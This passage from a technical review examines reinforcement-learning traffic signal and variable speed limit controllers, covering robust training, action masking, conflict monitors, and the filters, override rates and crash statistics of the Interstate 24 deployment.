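Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, tried this on a simulated grid of nine junctions, spaced like those in central Athens. They used eight demand patterns, one from recorded vehicle movements in Athens and seven synthetic. Each sends 5,000 vehicles an hour into the grid, but along different routes. The program that chooses among the patterns is a contextual bandit, which observes a situation, makes a choice and receives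 a score for that choice, without planning further ahead. The training has five steps:

1. The researchers train the signal policy on evenly spread demand and freeze it.
2. Every ten minutes of simulated time, the bandit receives the average speed and density at each junction, 18 numbers in all. It gives each demand pattern a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. The simulator mixes the patterns in those proportions. If a road receives 900 vehicles an hour in one pattern and 400 in another, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give it 750.
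4. The frozen policy controls the lights for the next ten minutes. The bandit's score is the total time that vehicles spend waiting, and its training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Over many rounds it comes to favour the mixes that this policy handles worst.
5. The researchers freeze the bandit, unfreeze the policy, and train the policy further on the mixes that the bandit selects.

After this retraining, the worst observed average speed rose by 38.4%, from 4.71 to 6.52 metres a second, and the longest average queue fell by 51.2%, from 105 vehicles to 51. Each of these comparisons is between two different patterns, because the hardest pattern before retraining was no longer the hardest afterwards. When each pattern is compared with itself, speeds rose by 16% to 77% and queues shrank by 21% to 69%.

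The Athens pattern produced the longest queues before retraining. This is surprising because the researchers describe the pattern as relatively balanced, and it had only 4% more traffic than the balanced demand the policy was trained on. An engineer listing difficult cases by hand might well have left it out, which is a good argument for searching for such cases automatically.

A ninth pattern, based on the American city of Sioux Falls, was not used in either round of training. Retraining raised the average speed on it by 23% and cut queues by 42%. But it was not a hard case, because even before retraining the policy had achieved higher speeds on only two of the other eight patterns and shorter queues on only two.

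It is also unclear how much the bandit contributed. The original policy was trained on a single pattern, so any varied training might have helped. Pei and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the eight patterns in equal shares, which would have separated the effect of the bandit from that of variety. They do acknowledge that the bandit learned to exploit the original policy and that the retrained policy may fail on different mixes.

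The same group's follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, addresses much of this. The bandit keeps learning while the policy retrains, and the baseline policies were already trained on all 11 demand patterns. On a grid of 25 junctions and a simulated part of Monaco with 30, the researchers applied the method to PPO, a simple form of Q-learning (IQL-LR), and two actor–critic methods (IA2C and MA2C), which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The table gives the average queue, in vehicles, on whichever pattern was worst.

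| Training method | Grid, before and after | Monaco, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 220 → 180 (−18%) | 203 → 55 (−73%) |
| MA2C | 203 → 149 (−27%) | 49 → 47 (−3%) |
| IQL-LR | 351 → 280 (−20%) | 315 → 81 (−74%) |
| PPO | 250 → 34 (−87%) | 215 → 55 (−74%) |

In Monaco, MA2C's worst queue before robust training was shorter than the other three methods' worst queues after it. MA2C gives each junction's policy information about what neighbouring policies have recently been likely to do. Policy design can therefore matter more than the choice of training demand, although MA2C had no such lead on the grid.

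The researchers note that a baseline near standstill inflates some of the percentage gains. With IQL-LR, the worst average speed in Monaco rose by 558%, but only from 0.38 to 2.50 metres a second, or 9 kilometres an hour. Retraining also added 1,000 episodes of 1,320 decisions each to the million steps of baseline training, and this extra training alone may account for some of the gain. The researchers leave a comparison with longer baseline training to future work.

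The researchers also withheld one pattern per network from training, and all four methods did better on it after retraining. The researchers say the reliability of this result needs further investigation. Neither of the group's two studies included fixed-time or actuated signals, so they don't show whether the retrained policies would improve on a city's existing lights.

### Whether broader training makes a filter unnecessary

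If a policy coped with all the traffic it met, a filter would have nothing to correct. The experiments give this idea some support, since a policy that failed when trained on one demand pattern coped when trained on three, even though neither version had seen the test demand. Taschin and colleagues treat a sufficiently robust policy as one of two routes to safe deployment. The other is a monitor that detects unfamiliar traffic and switches to a different policy.

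Broader training widens the range of traffic a policy has practised on but gives no bound on what happens outside that range. Robust training has the same limit, because a mix of patterns cannot put more traffic on a road than the heaviest pattern in the list does. Each of the eight patterns for the Athens grid totals 5,000 vehicles an hour, so every mix does too. The bandit can search for the worst traffic within those limits, but it can't produce a day with 15% more cars. The simulation lemma applies outside the training range, but its bound holds for any policy and is too loose to be much use even for small shifts.

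The evidence inside the range consists of averages over a few runs. Pei and colleagues ran each pattern ten times per policy. Even if none of the ten runs ended in gridlock, the true chance of gridlock could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because a policy with that chance would still avoid gridlock in all ten runs about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that future traffic follows the tested pattern.

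The experiments measured performance in terms of delays, queues and speeds. They did not test whether a policy would learn to avoid conflicting greens, because the set-ups enforced signal safety rules separately from the learned policy. On the Athens grid, for example, every phase change triggered five seconds of yellow and all-red. Nobody compared a broadly trained policy without such rules to a narrowly trained one with them, and there would be little reason to rely on training for something that a simple check can enforce. The Kuwait simulation also assumed that every driver obeys the lights, so it could not have shown collisions caused by drivers who don't.

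Broader training should still reduce how often a filter or fallback controller has to step in. The remaining interventions will tend to happen in the conditions least like those in training, where test results are the least reliable guide to what the policy will do.

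## Filters that enforce fixed rules on the output

The strongest argument for runtime filters is that they can enforce an output constraint in any traffic, including conditions the controller was not trained on. This guarantee also matters for deployment. Chen and colleagues expect that traffic authorities will not trust a learned controller without assurance that it follows rules such as minimum green times.

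### Why unseen traffic does not weaken an output rule

Let z be the variables the filter relies on, which are assumed to be correct: the current phase, its elapsed time, and the phases before it. The filter uses z to compute A(z), a set containing only actions that comply with the output constraint. The policy receives an observation o, which may be unlike anything in its training, and may select any action, but the filter passes on only an action from A(z).

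Proposition: suppose that at every decision

1. A(z) contains at least one action,
2. z matches the true state of the lights, and
3. the device carries out the action it receives.

Then the lights comply with the output constraint at every step, whatever o is.

The action sent always complies with the rules because it belongs to A(z), which contains only compliant actions, and o plays no part in computing A(z). This proof does not use training data, so it has no term like the ε of the simulation lemma that grows as traffic changes. It holds for a policy that chooses at random as well as for very complicated policies. In *ReasonLight* (2026), for example, a large model trained on several kinds of data refines the action that a reinforcement-learning policy proposes, but the set of available phases still comes from the junction's configuration and the current signal state.

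The same reasoning applies to any rule on the output alone, including the limits on speed steps for motorway signs that *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) builds into its controller. It does not apply to state constraints such as avoiding collisions.

The conditions are easier to state than to meet, as the minimum green time shows. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) defines A(z), the set of phases allowed in state z, as {q} if the current phase q has been green for less than the minimum, and as every phase otherwise. The green time must exclude the yellow interval. Suppose a change of phase takes four seconds of yellow and two of all-red, and a programmer starts the clock when the policy chooses the new phase. Six seconds of a seven-second minimum would pass before the green appeared, and the green could end after one second. The filter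 would apply the rule correctly, but the green time recorded in z would be wrong.

### Action masking at the Lemgo junction

Müller and Sabatelli's policy can choose among eight phases, none of which gives green at the same time to flows that must never meet. The phases deliberately allow some milder conflicts. In phase 3, cars from the west and east have green for all directions, so a driver turning left must give way to oncoming cars. The filter relies on traffic engineers' judgement about which conflicts can be left to drivers.

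Changes of phase need rules too, because cars from the old phase may still be inside the junction. Müller and Sabatelli represent the phases as points and the permitted changes as arrows between them. For each arrow, a function uses the sequence and durations of the phases so far to return 1 if the change is currently allowed and 0 if it isn't. Each phase also has an arrow to itself, whose function returns 0 once the phase reaches its maximum duration. The results form the mask, a row of eight ones and zeros.

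Suppose that phase 3 is showing and the queue is now on the north–south road. The policy might otherwise select phase 7, which gives that road green, but a zero in the mask blocks it. The controller must first go through phase 1, in which every light is red. After more than six seconds, when the last cars from the west and east have cleared the junction, the mask allows phase 7.

A policy network gives each action a score. The probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* masks each forbidden action by replacing its score with a very large negative number. If the first action is forbidden, its probability falls to zero and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

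If the rules forbid every phase, this method gives all the phases equally low scores and therefore equal probabilities, so the program picks a forbidden phase at random. A filter therefore needs an explicit instruction for this case. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing controller that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains.

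Müller and Sabatelli also used masking for rules that have little to do with collisions. During training, their policy sometimes switched from phase 3 to all-red and then straight back to phase 3 because new cars had arrived from the west or east. Drivers waiting on the other road did not get a green light. This sequence may well earn the most reward, but it is stressful for drivers, so a second mask forbids it, and an action must pass both masks.

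### Masking before the choice or correcting it afterwards

A filter can also let the policy choose freely and then replace a forbidden choice. In Müller and Sabatelli's earlier design, the filter responded to an illegal request by keeping the current phase or, if that phase had reached its maximum duration, moving the lights to the next one. Both designs give the same guarantee about how the lights behave, but the policy learns different things under each.

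The experiment compared three controllers, each trained five times and then run ten times in the simulator. Müller and Sabatelli report averages for the best three of the five trained policies. The table also shows the average reward over all five, calculated from their individual results. Rewards are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Reward, best three | Reward, all five | Queue, best three | Longest pedestrian wait, best three |
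|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction afterwards | −749 | −963 | 55.0 m | 14.1 s |
| Masking, safety rules | −707 | −721 | 51.3 m | 18.7 s |
| Masking, safety and predictability rules | −750 | −757 | 53.5 m | 14.8 s |

Two of the five policies trained with correction got stuck at poor performance, and the best-three average excludes them. No masked policy got stuck, which Müller and Sabatelli attribute to masking leaving fewer actions to explore. Another likely reason is that correction gives misleading feedback during training. When the policy requests an illegal phase and the filter holds the current one, the training algorithm treats the results of holding as results of the request.

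The predictability rules reduced the reward by 5% to 6% in traffic like that of the training afternoon. They also brought pedestrian waits back down. With safety rules alone, the policy had increased its reward by favouring cars over pedestrians, which broke no rule.

One junction and five training runs are too few to show that masking is better in general. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them. That survey also discusses penalizing the policy whenever the filter changes its action, so that the policy learns where the limits are. Müller and Sabatelli's reward had no such penalty, so their correction method may have performed worse than it could have.

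Masking also deprives engineers of a warning sign in service. The policy can never choose a forbidden phase, so the override rate is always zero. Engineers could instead log how often the mask removed the phase with the highest score. A rise in that figure would suggest that the policy was facing conditions its training had not prepared it for.

Other designs enforce the rules outside the policy. The simulator can enforce them, as in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) instead builds them into the list of actions. Each of its 152 actions combines one of four phases with a green of 8 to 45 whole seconds, so the policy cannot choose a shorter or longer green. Every phase change includes three seconds of amber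 and two of all-red.

### The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet

A mask is software, so it can't guarantee that its record of the lights is right or that the hardware carries out commands correctly. Signal cabinets in North America commonly contain a separate device to check for such faults, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, which long predates learned controllers. NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), an American electrical manufacturers' association standard no longer recommended for new designs, describes how one works.

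The monitor measures voltage at the terminals that connect the cabinet to the lights, so it responds to the power going to the lamps, whatever the controller commanded. It must trip if two conflicting channels have a green, yellow or walk signal on together for 450 milliseconds or more. It must not trip if the overlap lasts less than 200 milliseconds, and it may or may not trip for overlaps in between. It must also trip if a channel has no signal on for a full second, since a dark light is dangerous too. Once it has tripped over a conflict, it stays tripped until someone resets it, even if the power is cut and restored.

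A mask aims to prevent a conflict, whereas the monitor limits how long one lasts. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about six metres in 450 milliseconds.

When the monitor trips, it switches the junction to flashing lights. In California, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal to have an independent flasher that keeps working even if someone removes the controller. All ordinary greens go dark during flashing. A scheduled change to flashing must show yellow before any red, but the monitor may start the flashing at any moment. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. Drivers then have to stop and take turns, which is slow, so the fallback sacrifices the performance target to protect the output constraint.

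According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* of the U.S. Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), newer monitors also check for yellow or all-red intervals that are too short or missing, and for loss of the signal the controller sends to report that it is working. Connecticut's 2020 to 2023 specification requires a monitor that can communicate over the network without relying on the controller.

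The monitor's guarantee depends on its own table of compatible channels. Under the NEMA standard, the monitor treats every pair of channels as conflicting unless a technician solders a wire onto a card to mark the pair as compatible. A standard eight-phase junction has 28 pairs, and eight of them get a wire. This default is sensible because a missing wire causes needless flashing, which someone will soon notice. An extra wire is worse because the monitor will fail to detect a real conflict, and nothing will reveal the mistake until that conflict occurs.

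Maintenance crews therefore test conflict monitors. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) has them create conflicts one by one from a sheet drawn up for the junction. It also warns that the wiring at some junctions holds the red inputs of two channels permanently on, so the monitor cannot detect a failed red on those channels. Not every signal has a monitor. FHWA's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) says that the national manual recommends one for temporary and portable signals but allows highway agencies to use other adequate means.

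### A junction that keeps every rule and still fills up

At a hypothetical junction of two roads, each green lasts at least seven seconds and is followed by four seconds of yellow and two of all-red. Each approach has the saturation flow used earlier, 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. A policy trained in light traffic could reasonably learn to switch as soon as the rules allow, because short greens keep waits short when few cars arrive.

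Each phase then takes 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 seconds, and the full cycle takes 26. An approach has green for 7 of every 26 seconds, so its capacity is 1,800 × 7/26, or about 485 vehicles an hour. For 12 of the 26 seconds, neither road has green.

If demand rises to 600 vehicles an hour on each approach, each queue grows by about 115 vehicles an hour, and a driver who joins after an hour waits about 14 minutes. Every green has still lasted long enough, every yellow has appeared and no conflicting lights have shown, so the mask has worked perfectly and nothing has happened that would trip the monitor. The junction could easily serve this traffic with longer greens. Greens of 12 seconds would give each approach 12 of every 36 seconds, enough for exactly 600 vehicles an hour, and anything longer would leave spare capacity.

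A policy can also fail by keeping one road on red for too long. The four-phase design with 152 actions forbids choosing the same phase twice in a row, but under that rule alone, a policy could still alternate between two phases forever and never serve the other two.

### Rules that limit congestion, and what they cost

A maximum red time limits how long the neglected road waits for a green. The NEMA standard includes a similar rule, a maximum green time that starts counting when a vehicle arrives on a conflicting approach. The junction that switches too often needs a longer minimum green instead. A maximum red of 60 seconds would have no effect there, because no approach goes more than 19 seconds without green.

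If a filter sets minimum and maximum green times and fixes the order of phases, engineers can calculate the least green time any policy could give an approach. At the two-road junction, the limits of 15 and 60 seconds from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* would guarantee each approach at least 15 seconds of green in every 87, enough for about 310 vehicles an hour. To guarantee 600 vehicles an hour on both approaches, the maximum green must be at least 12 seconds less than twice the minimum.

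| Shortest green | Longest green that still guarantees 600 an hour | Longest time without green |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 12 s | 24 s |
| 15 s | 18 s | 30 s |
| 20 s | 28 s | 40 s |
| 30 s | 48 s | 60 s |

In the first row, the limits leave the policy no choice, so the controller runs a fixed-time plan. The last row leaves it 18 seconds of choice, but at night a driver who arrives just as the other road turns green must wait at least 36 seconds, even if that road is empty. The limits also prevent the policy from giving one road a much larger share when demand is lopsided. Similarly, Müller and Sabatelli rejected a fixed phase order because skipping a phase clears cars faster when far more come from the west than from the east.

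Even then, the filter guarantees only the share of green time. If heavy rain cuts the saturation flow to 1,600 vehicles an hour, a one-third share of green serves 533 vehicles an hour, and the queues grow again.

Extra rules can also contradict one another. At a junction with four phases, a minimum green of 15 seconds and six-second changes between phases, an approach must go at least 69 seconds without green if every phase gets its turn. A rule limiting that time to 60 seconds would eventually leave the filter with no permitted action. Because the phases and timers have a limited number of combinations, engineers can check them all in advance and remove any choice that leads to such a conflict.

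A rule based on queues is more flexible. It might hold a green for up to 60 seconds while more than 20 cars are waiting. With long queues on both roads, each approach would get 60 of every 132 seconds, enough for 818 vehicles an hour. At night the greens could stay short. But the filter now depends on detector readings. If the detector on one road sticks at 30 cars, that road gets 60 seconds every time. If the policy keeps giving the other road only seven seconds, the other road's capacity falls to about 160 vehicles an hour.

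The filter can still enforce the rules on colours and timing despite such a fault if it applies the queue rule only to actions that those rules already permit. But whether it can always keep the queue to 30 cars or fewer depends on how many cars arrive next.

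## The Interstate 24 speed-limit system: its guards and its field record

A learned policy, surrounded by filters that enforce fixed rules, has set speed limits on Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, since 8 March 2024. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 overhead gantries that carry speed-limit signs along 17 miles of the road. They stand about half a mile apart, with 34 for traffic towards Nashville and 33 for traffic leaving it, and the system chooses a limit for each one every 30 seconds. Its main purpose is to warn drivers, so someone approaching a queue should pass signs for 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph before reaching it.

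### Training on seven simulated miles

In the *MARVEL* study, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road. The same policy controlled each of eight gantries upstream of a busy on-ramp, using that gantry's own readings. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour arrived on the main road, enough to form a queue. The flow then halved to let the queue clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs. One training run took about twelve and a half hours on a single computer.

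At each gantry, the policy receives the local speed and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is at the sensor), the same two readings from the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The program starts at the downstream end of the road and works upstream, so each limit is available when the policy chooses the next one.

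The reward has three parts. The policy loses 2 points if traffic is moving at 35 mph or slower and the sign shows anything but 30. It loses 1.2 points if a sign's limit is 20 mph above the next one downstream, and gains some if the step between the two signs is permitted. It also gains half a point when traffic moves at 70 mph or faster, and less when traffic is slower. Because these parts are added together, the policy can score higher by breaking the rule on steps if it gains enough from the other parts. In simulated tests on the full 17 miles, the policy without a mask broke that rule 0.9 times per three-hour run in one scenario and 2.0 times in another. With the mask, it never broke the rule, and queues and speeds hardly changed.

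Those simulations also varied demand and the share of drivers who obeyed. The policy cut the variation in speed between neighbouring sensors by more than half compared with a fixed limit of 70 mph, which suggests a smoother approach to the queue. But the simulations gave no sign of faster journeys. The longest queue was 29% longer than under the fixed limit when 5% of drivers obeyed, and four times as long when all did. The rule-based algorithm then in use on Interstate 24, which posts a limit close to the slowest speed measured ahead, lengthened queues even more.

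### Trials before the handover

Zhang and colleagues ran an open-loop trial with sensor data from 8 January 2024, in which the controller computed speed limits but did not send them to the signs. The morning peak contained repeated stop-and-go waves, and a crash at about 9:10 caused a further queue. The training simulation had included no crashes and no deliberate stop-and-go waves, yet the policy lowered the limits upstream of several early waves and of the crash. The researchers judged this from plots of speeds and limits, so the trial checked whether the behaviour was plausible but did not measure performance.

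The policy ran in open loop from 1 January until it took over the signs on 8 March. Every new version of the software goes through similar stages, according to Zhang and colleagues. It first runs on live data for about a month at Vanderbilt University, where they developed it. Staff then connect it to the traffic centre's software and work through a checklist of expected responses. It controls the signs only after that, while a copy at Vanderbilt runs in parallel so that the team can spot disruptions quickly. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

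Open-loop trials test a policy with real demand and real sensors, but they can't show how traffic responds to its decisions. Until the handover, the rule-based algorithm controlled the signs on Interstate 24, so the learned policy's choices had no effect on traffic. This would be a serious gap at a traffic light, where every driver who stops at a red changes the next sensor reading. If few drivers on the motorway obey the limits, as the researchers assumed, the policy's choices alter traffic much less, and open-loop results are a better guide to how it performs in service.

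### One row of gantries through the guards

The policy's choice passes through four guards before it leaves the program.

1. **Mask.** The U.S. manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between consecutive gantries that announce slower traffic. The mask therefore removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one downstream.
2. **Speed matching.** If the policy picks 30, this guard replaces it with the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, but with no more than 10 mph above the downstream limit. If the policy picks 70 and occupancy has reached a threshold, the guard again substitutes the rounded-up speed. The result always stays between 30 and 70. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged.
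3. **Cap.** Most gantries may show up to 70 mph, but some have a maximum of 65 or 55. The guard lowers any limit above the local maximum.
4. **Debounce.** A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both of its neighbours. If it does, the guard lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

The traffic centre asked for speed matching so that its operators could explain the limits to drivers. The requirement also rules out cleverer strategies, such as dissolving a stop-and-go wave by slowing traffic well before it.

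Suppose drivers pass seven gantries in order from A to G. Traffic is slow at A, C and D, the road is clear from E onwards, and G has a cap of 55. The speeds and the policy's choices in this table are invented, and all figures are in mph.

| Gantry | Measured speed | Policy's first choice | After mask | After speed matching | After cap | After debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
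| B | 47 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 36 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| E | 64 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| F | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| G | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |

The program applies the mask and speed matching at one gantry before it moves to the next one upstream. At C, speed matching raises the policy's limit from 30 to 40 because traffic is moving at 36. The mask at B then uses the corrected 40 and allows a limit of up to 50. After finishing the row, the program makes two more passes from G, first to apply the caps and then to look for bounces. It finds a bounce at B, where the limit is 50 and the gantries on either side show 30 and 40.

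### Whether a later guard can undo an earlier one

Zhang and colleagues do not report how the guards interact. The following check uses their published formulas, not records of the signs.

Speed matching cannot violate the mask's constraint. When the policy picks 30, the formula keeps the substitute within 10 mph of the downstream limit. When the policy picks 70, the mask has already ensured that the downstream gantry shows at least 60, and no substitute exceeds 70, so the substitute is at most 10 mph above the downstream limit.

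The cap can undo it. In the table, drivers see 70 at F and 55 at G, a drop of 15 mph. The program set F's limit before it lowered G's, and it does not reapply the mask afterward. The debounce guard doesn't prevent this either, because F is no higher than E.

Drivers may never have seen such a drop. If a gantry with a maximum of 65 separates the 70s from the 55s, the steps are only 5 and 10 mph. Temporary caps are a bigger concern. Operators can set their own maximum during roadworks, and a cap of 50 at one gantry could produce a drop of 20 mph unless they also lowered the limits upstream. NewsChannel 5's *TDOT confirms I-24 design shift as DriveTN eyes Choice Lanes* (2026) reports plans for two priced lanes in each direction, due to open in 2034 and 2035, so more roadworks are on the way. Measuring the mask's 10 mph from the capped limit would be a simple remedy, as F could then show at most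 60.

Two accounts of the system give different debounce formulas. The formula in Zhang and colleagues (2025) sets the offending gantry to the higher of its neighbours' limits, while the one in Zhang and colleagues (2024) sets it to the lower. At B the lower value is 30, which leaves C's 40 between two 30s and so creates a new bounce at a gantry the program has already passed. It also puts a 30 mph limit over traffic moving at 47 mph. Taking the higher value can never create a bounce, because the corrected gantry still shows at least as high a limit as either neighbour. The 2025 formula is therefore probably the right one, and the published code should show which version the team deployed.

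The traffic centre's own software, SmartWay CS, does a final check outside the program. It checks that the finished row meets every constraint before posting it. This check has much the same role as the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet, and it could catch the 15 mph drop. Zhang and colleagues do not say what the software does with a row that fails, or how often rows have failed.

### How to read the override rate

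Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system logged 34,032,683 decisions, about 96% of the total if every gantry had made one decision every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report how often the policy's choice was used unchanged and, when it wasn't, which guard changed it.

| Gantries and period | Policy unaltered | Speed matching | Cap | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
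| All westbound, peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| All eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Westbound without special caps, whole day | 98.4% | 1.3% | – | 0.3% |
| Westbound without special caps, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | – | 1.8% |
| Eastbound without special caps, whole day | 97.6% | 2.1% | – | 0.3% |
| Eastbound without special caps, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | – | 1.8% |

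The paper's abstract says the policy's own choice reached the sign "up to 98%" of the time, but that holds only for gantries without a special speed cap. At the six westbound gantries with one, the share was only about 1% to 2%, assuming every gantry contributed equally to the averages. This is mostly harmless. The policy was trained on a road where every gantry could show 70 mph, so in light traffic it repeatedly chooses 70 and the cap lowers it.

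In the eastbound peak, even without the capped gantries, the guards changed more than one in eight of the policy's decisions, mostly through speed matching. The researchers trained the policy and tested it in simulation only on the westbound road. Unfamiliar eastbound traffic may explain why speed matching changed decisions more than twice as often there as in the westbound peak, but nobody has tested this.

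A low override rate does not show that the policy is making good choices, partly because the researchers count a decision as the policy's own if the later guards leave it unchanged, even if the mask had already removed the limit the policy rated highest. Most decisions also concern free-flowing traffic, where 70 mph is obviously right, so whole-day averages are weak evidence of how the policy handles queues.

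A useless policy that ignored the sensors and always output the highest limit the mask allows would still score 95% if queues covered a tenth of all gantries over the day. In a long standing queue, speed matching would change the policy's 70 to 30 at one gantry. The next three gantries upstream would get 40, 50 and 60, because the mask lets the limit rise by only ten per gantry and speed matching leaves those values alone. At the fourth, the policy would output 70 again and the pattern would repeat. Debounce would lower each 60 to 50. Half the gantries in the queue would therefore count as overridden, and most would show limits far above the speed of the traffic.

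An override shows that the policy's choice broke a rule or differed from the radar reading, but the substitute may be no better if that reading is wrong.

The rate is more useful as a trend, because a sudden change would suggest that the traffic or the sensors had changed. In the first seven weeks of service, Zhang and colleagues found that 98.4% of westbound and 97.5% of eastbound decisions passed unaltered at gantries without special caps. The six-month figures are almost identical, although they include those seven weeks. The six months ran from March to September, so they include no winter.

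### The gap between simulated and real observations

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the simulator and the road by Wasserstein distance, and used the override rate to argue that the policy copes with it. The real samples, taken from the westbound peak on ten days, differed noticeably from one another, but less than they differed from the simulated samples.

The override rate is weak evidence that this gap does no harm, since even a policy that did not use its sensor data could have a low rate. The comparison also left out the eastbound road, where speed matching intervened most.

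Zhang and colleagues ran a better test, which checked whether drivers got the right warnings. They used I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 pole-mounted cameras that tracks individual vehicles along about four miles of the same road and covers seven westbound gantries. For the morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024, they simulated a vehicle entering each lane every 15 seconds and travelling at the speeds the cameras had measured.

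If such a vehicle dropped below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the vehicle passed. The success rate is the share of these cases in which it did. A warning counts as false if the gantry showed 30 but the vehicle stayed above 40 mph until the next gantry. The researchers then varied the algorithm, the data it received and the data they used to evaluate it.

| Algorithm | Data it received | Data used to judge it | Successful warnings | False warnings |
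|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The policy missed 2% of the warnings it should have given when judged by the radar data it receives, but 11.4% when judged by the cameras. The radar units stand about 0.3 miles apart, and the system averages their readings over all lanes and over 90 seconds, which can hide a short slowdown. For example, if traffic passes a unit at 20 mph for 30 seconds and then at 50 mph for a minute, with the same number of vehicles in each half-minute, the average is 40 mph.

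Speed matching works from the same averages, so it can't correct this kind of mistake. If the policy picks 70 because the radar missed a slow patch, the guard gets the same readings of fast traffic and low occupancy and lets the 70 through. The mask, the cap and debounce don't use sensor readings. So none of the four guards could have reliably prevented these missed warnings, and none would record them as overrides.

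Giving the same policy camera data cut the missed warnings from 11.4% to 6.0%, so nearly half of them came from the input rather than from what the policy had learned. Cameras on the whole corridor would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating finer speeds from the radar. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) does this for the 17 miles, using a method calibrated on the camera data. The reconstruction looks more detailed, but the researchers had no true speeds for the whole corridor to check it against.

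In the camera results, which also give the clearest comparison between the two systems, the rule-based algorithm missed 25.6% of warnings, more than twice as many as the learned policy, with a similar rate of false ones. The rule-based algorithm ran in open loop during this test, so it was responding to traffic whose drivers had seen the learned policy's signs. That probably made little difference, because few drivers obeyed them.

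### How quickly the limits respond to incidents

The policy was trained only on a queue at a busy on-ramp. Crashes and breakdowns cause non-recurrent congestion, which appears at unexpected places and times. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 such events by hand on plots of radar speeds from 1 January to 20 June 2024, a period that includes the open-loop weeks.

On average, the learned policy lowered the limit less than a minute after an event began, while the rule-based algorithm took 2.15 minutes. The paper reports a 75% reduction, which implies that the policy took about half a minute, or one or two decisions. The traffic centre also had records of 337 of the events, made on average more than nine minutes after they began. Some staff there now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of an incident and check the nearby cameras.

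This is good evidence that the policy can handle a type of event missing from its training. A crash and a busy on-ramp both produce slow traffic and high occupancy, and the policy needs only the queue's location, not its cause. But the start times came from the same radar that feeds the policy. If the radar registered a queue late, the marked start and the policy's response would both be late, and the measured delay would still be short.

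### Crashes before and after

The rule-based system went live on 20 June 2023. Zhang and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2025 paper that variable limits have reduced the crash rate by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, by 50%. They compared the year before the launch with the year after and split the crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning it showed a limit below its maximum.

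| Crashes a month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, but these percentages have different bases, so adding them is wrong. If crashes under active limits had also risen by 12%, there would have been 20.7 a month. The actual 15.8 is 24% below that, which is a sounder estimate of the share of crashes the limits prevented. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The total number of crashes did not fall, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by between 5% and 6%.

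The split between active and inactive limits is also uncertain. There were no variable limits in the first year, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found the older radar data too limited to represent traffic before the change and used speeds from another supplier. If the old data made the limits look active more often than they would have been, some crashes moved from one row to the other without any change in safety. One row fell by 2.6 a month and the other rose by 2.9, which would fit this explanation but would also fit a real benefit offset by heavier traffic.

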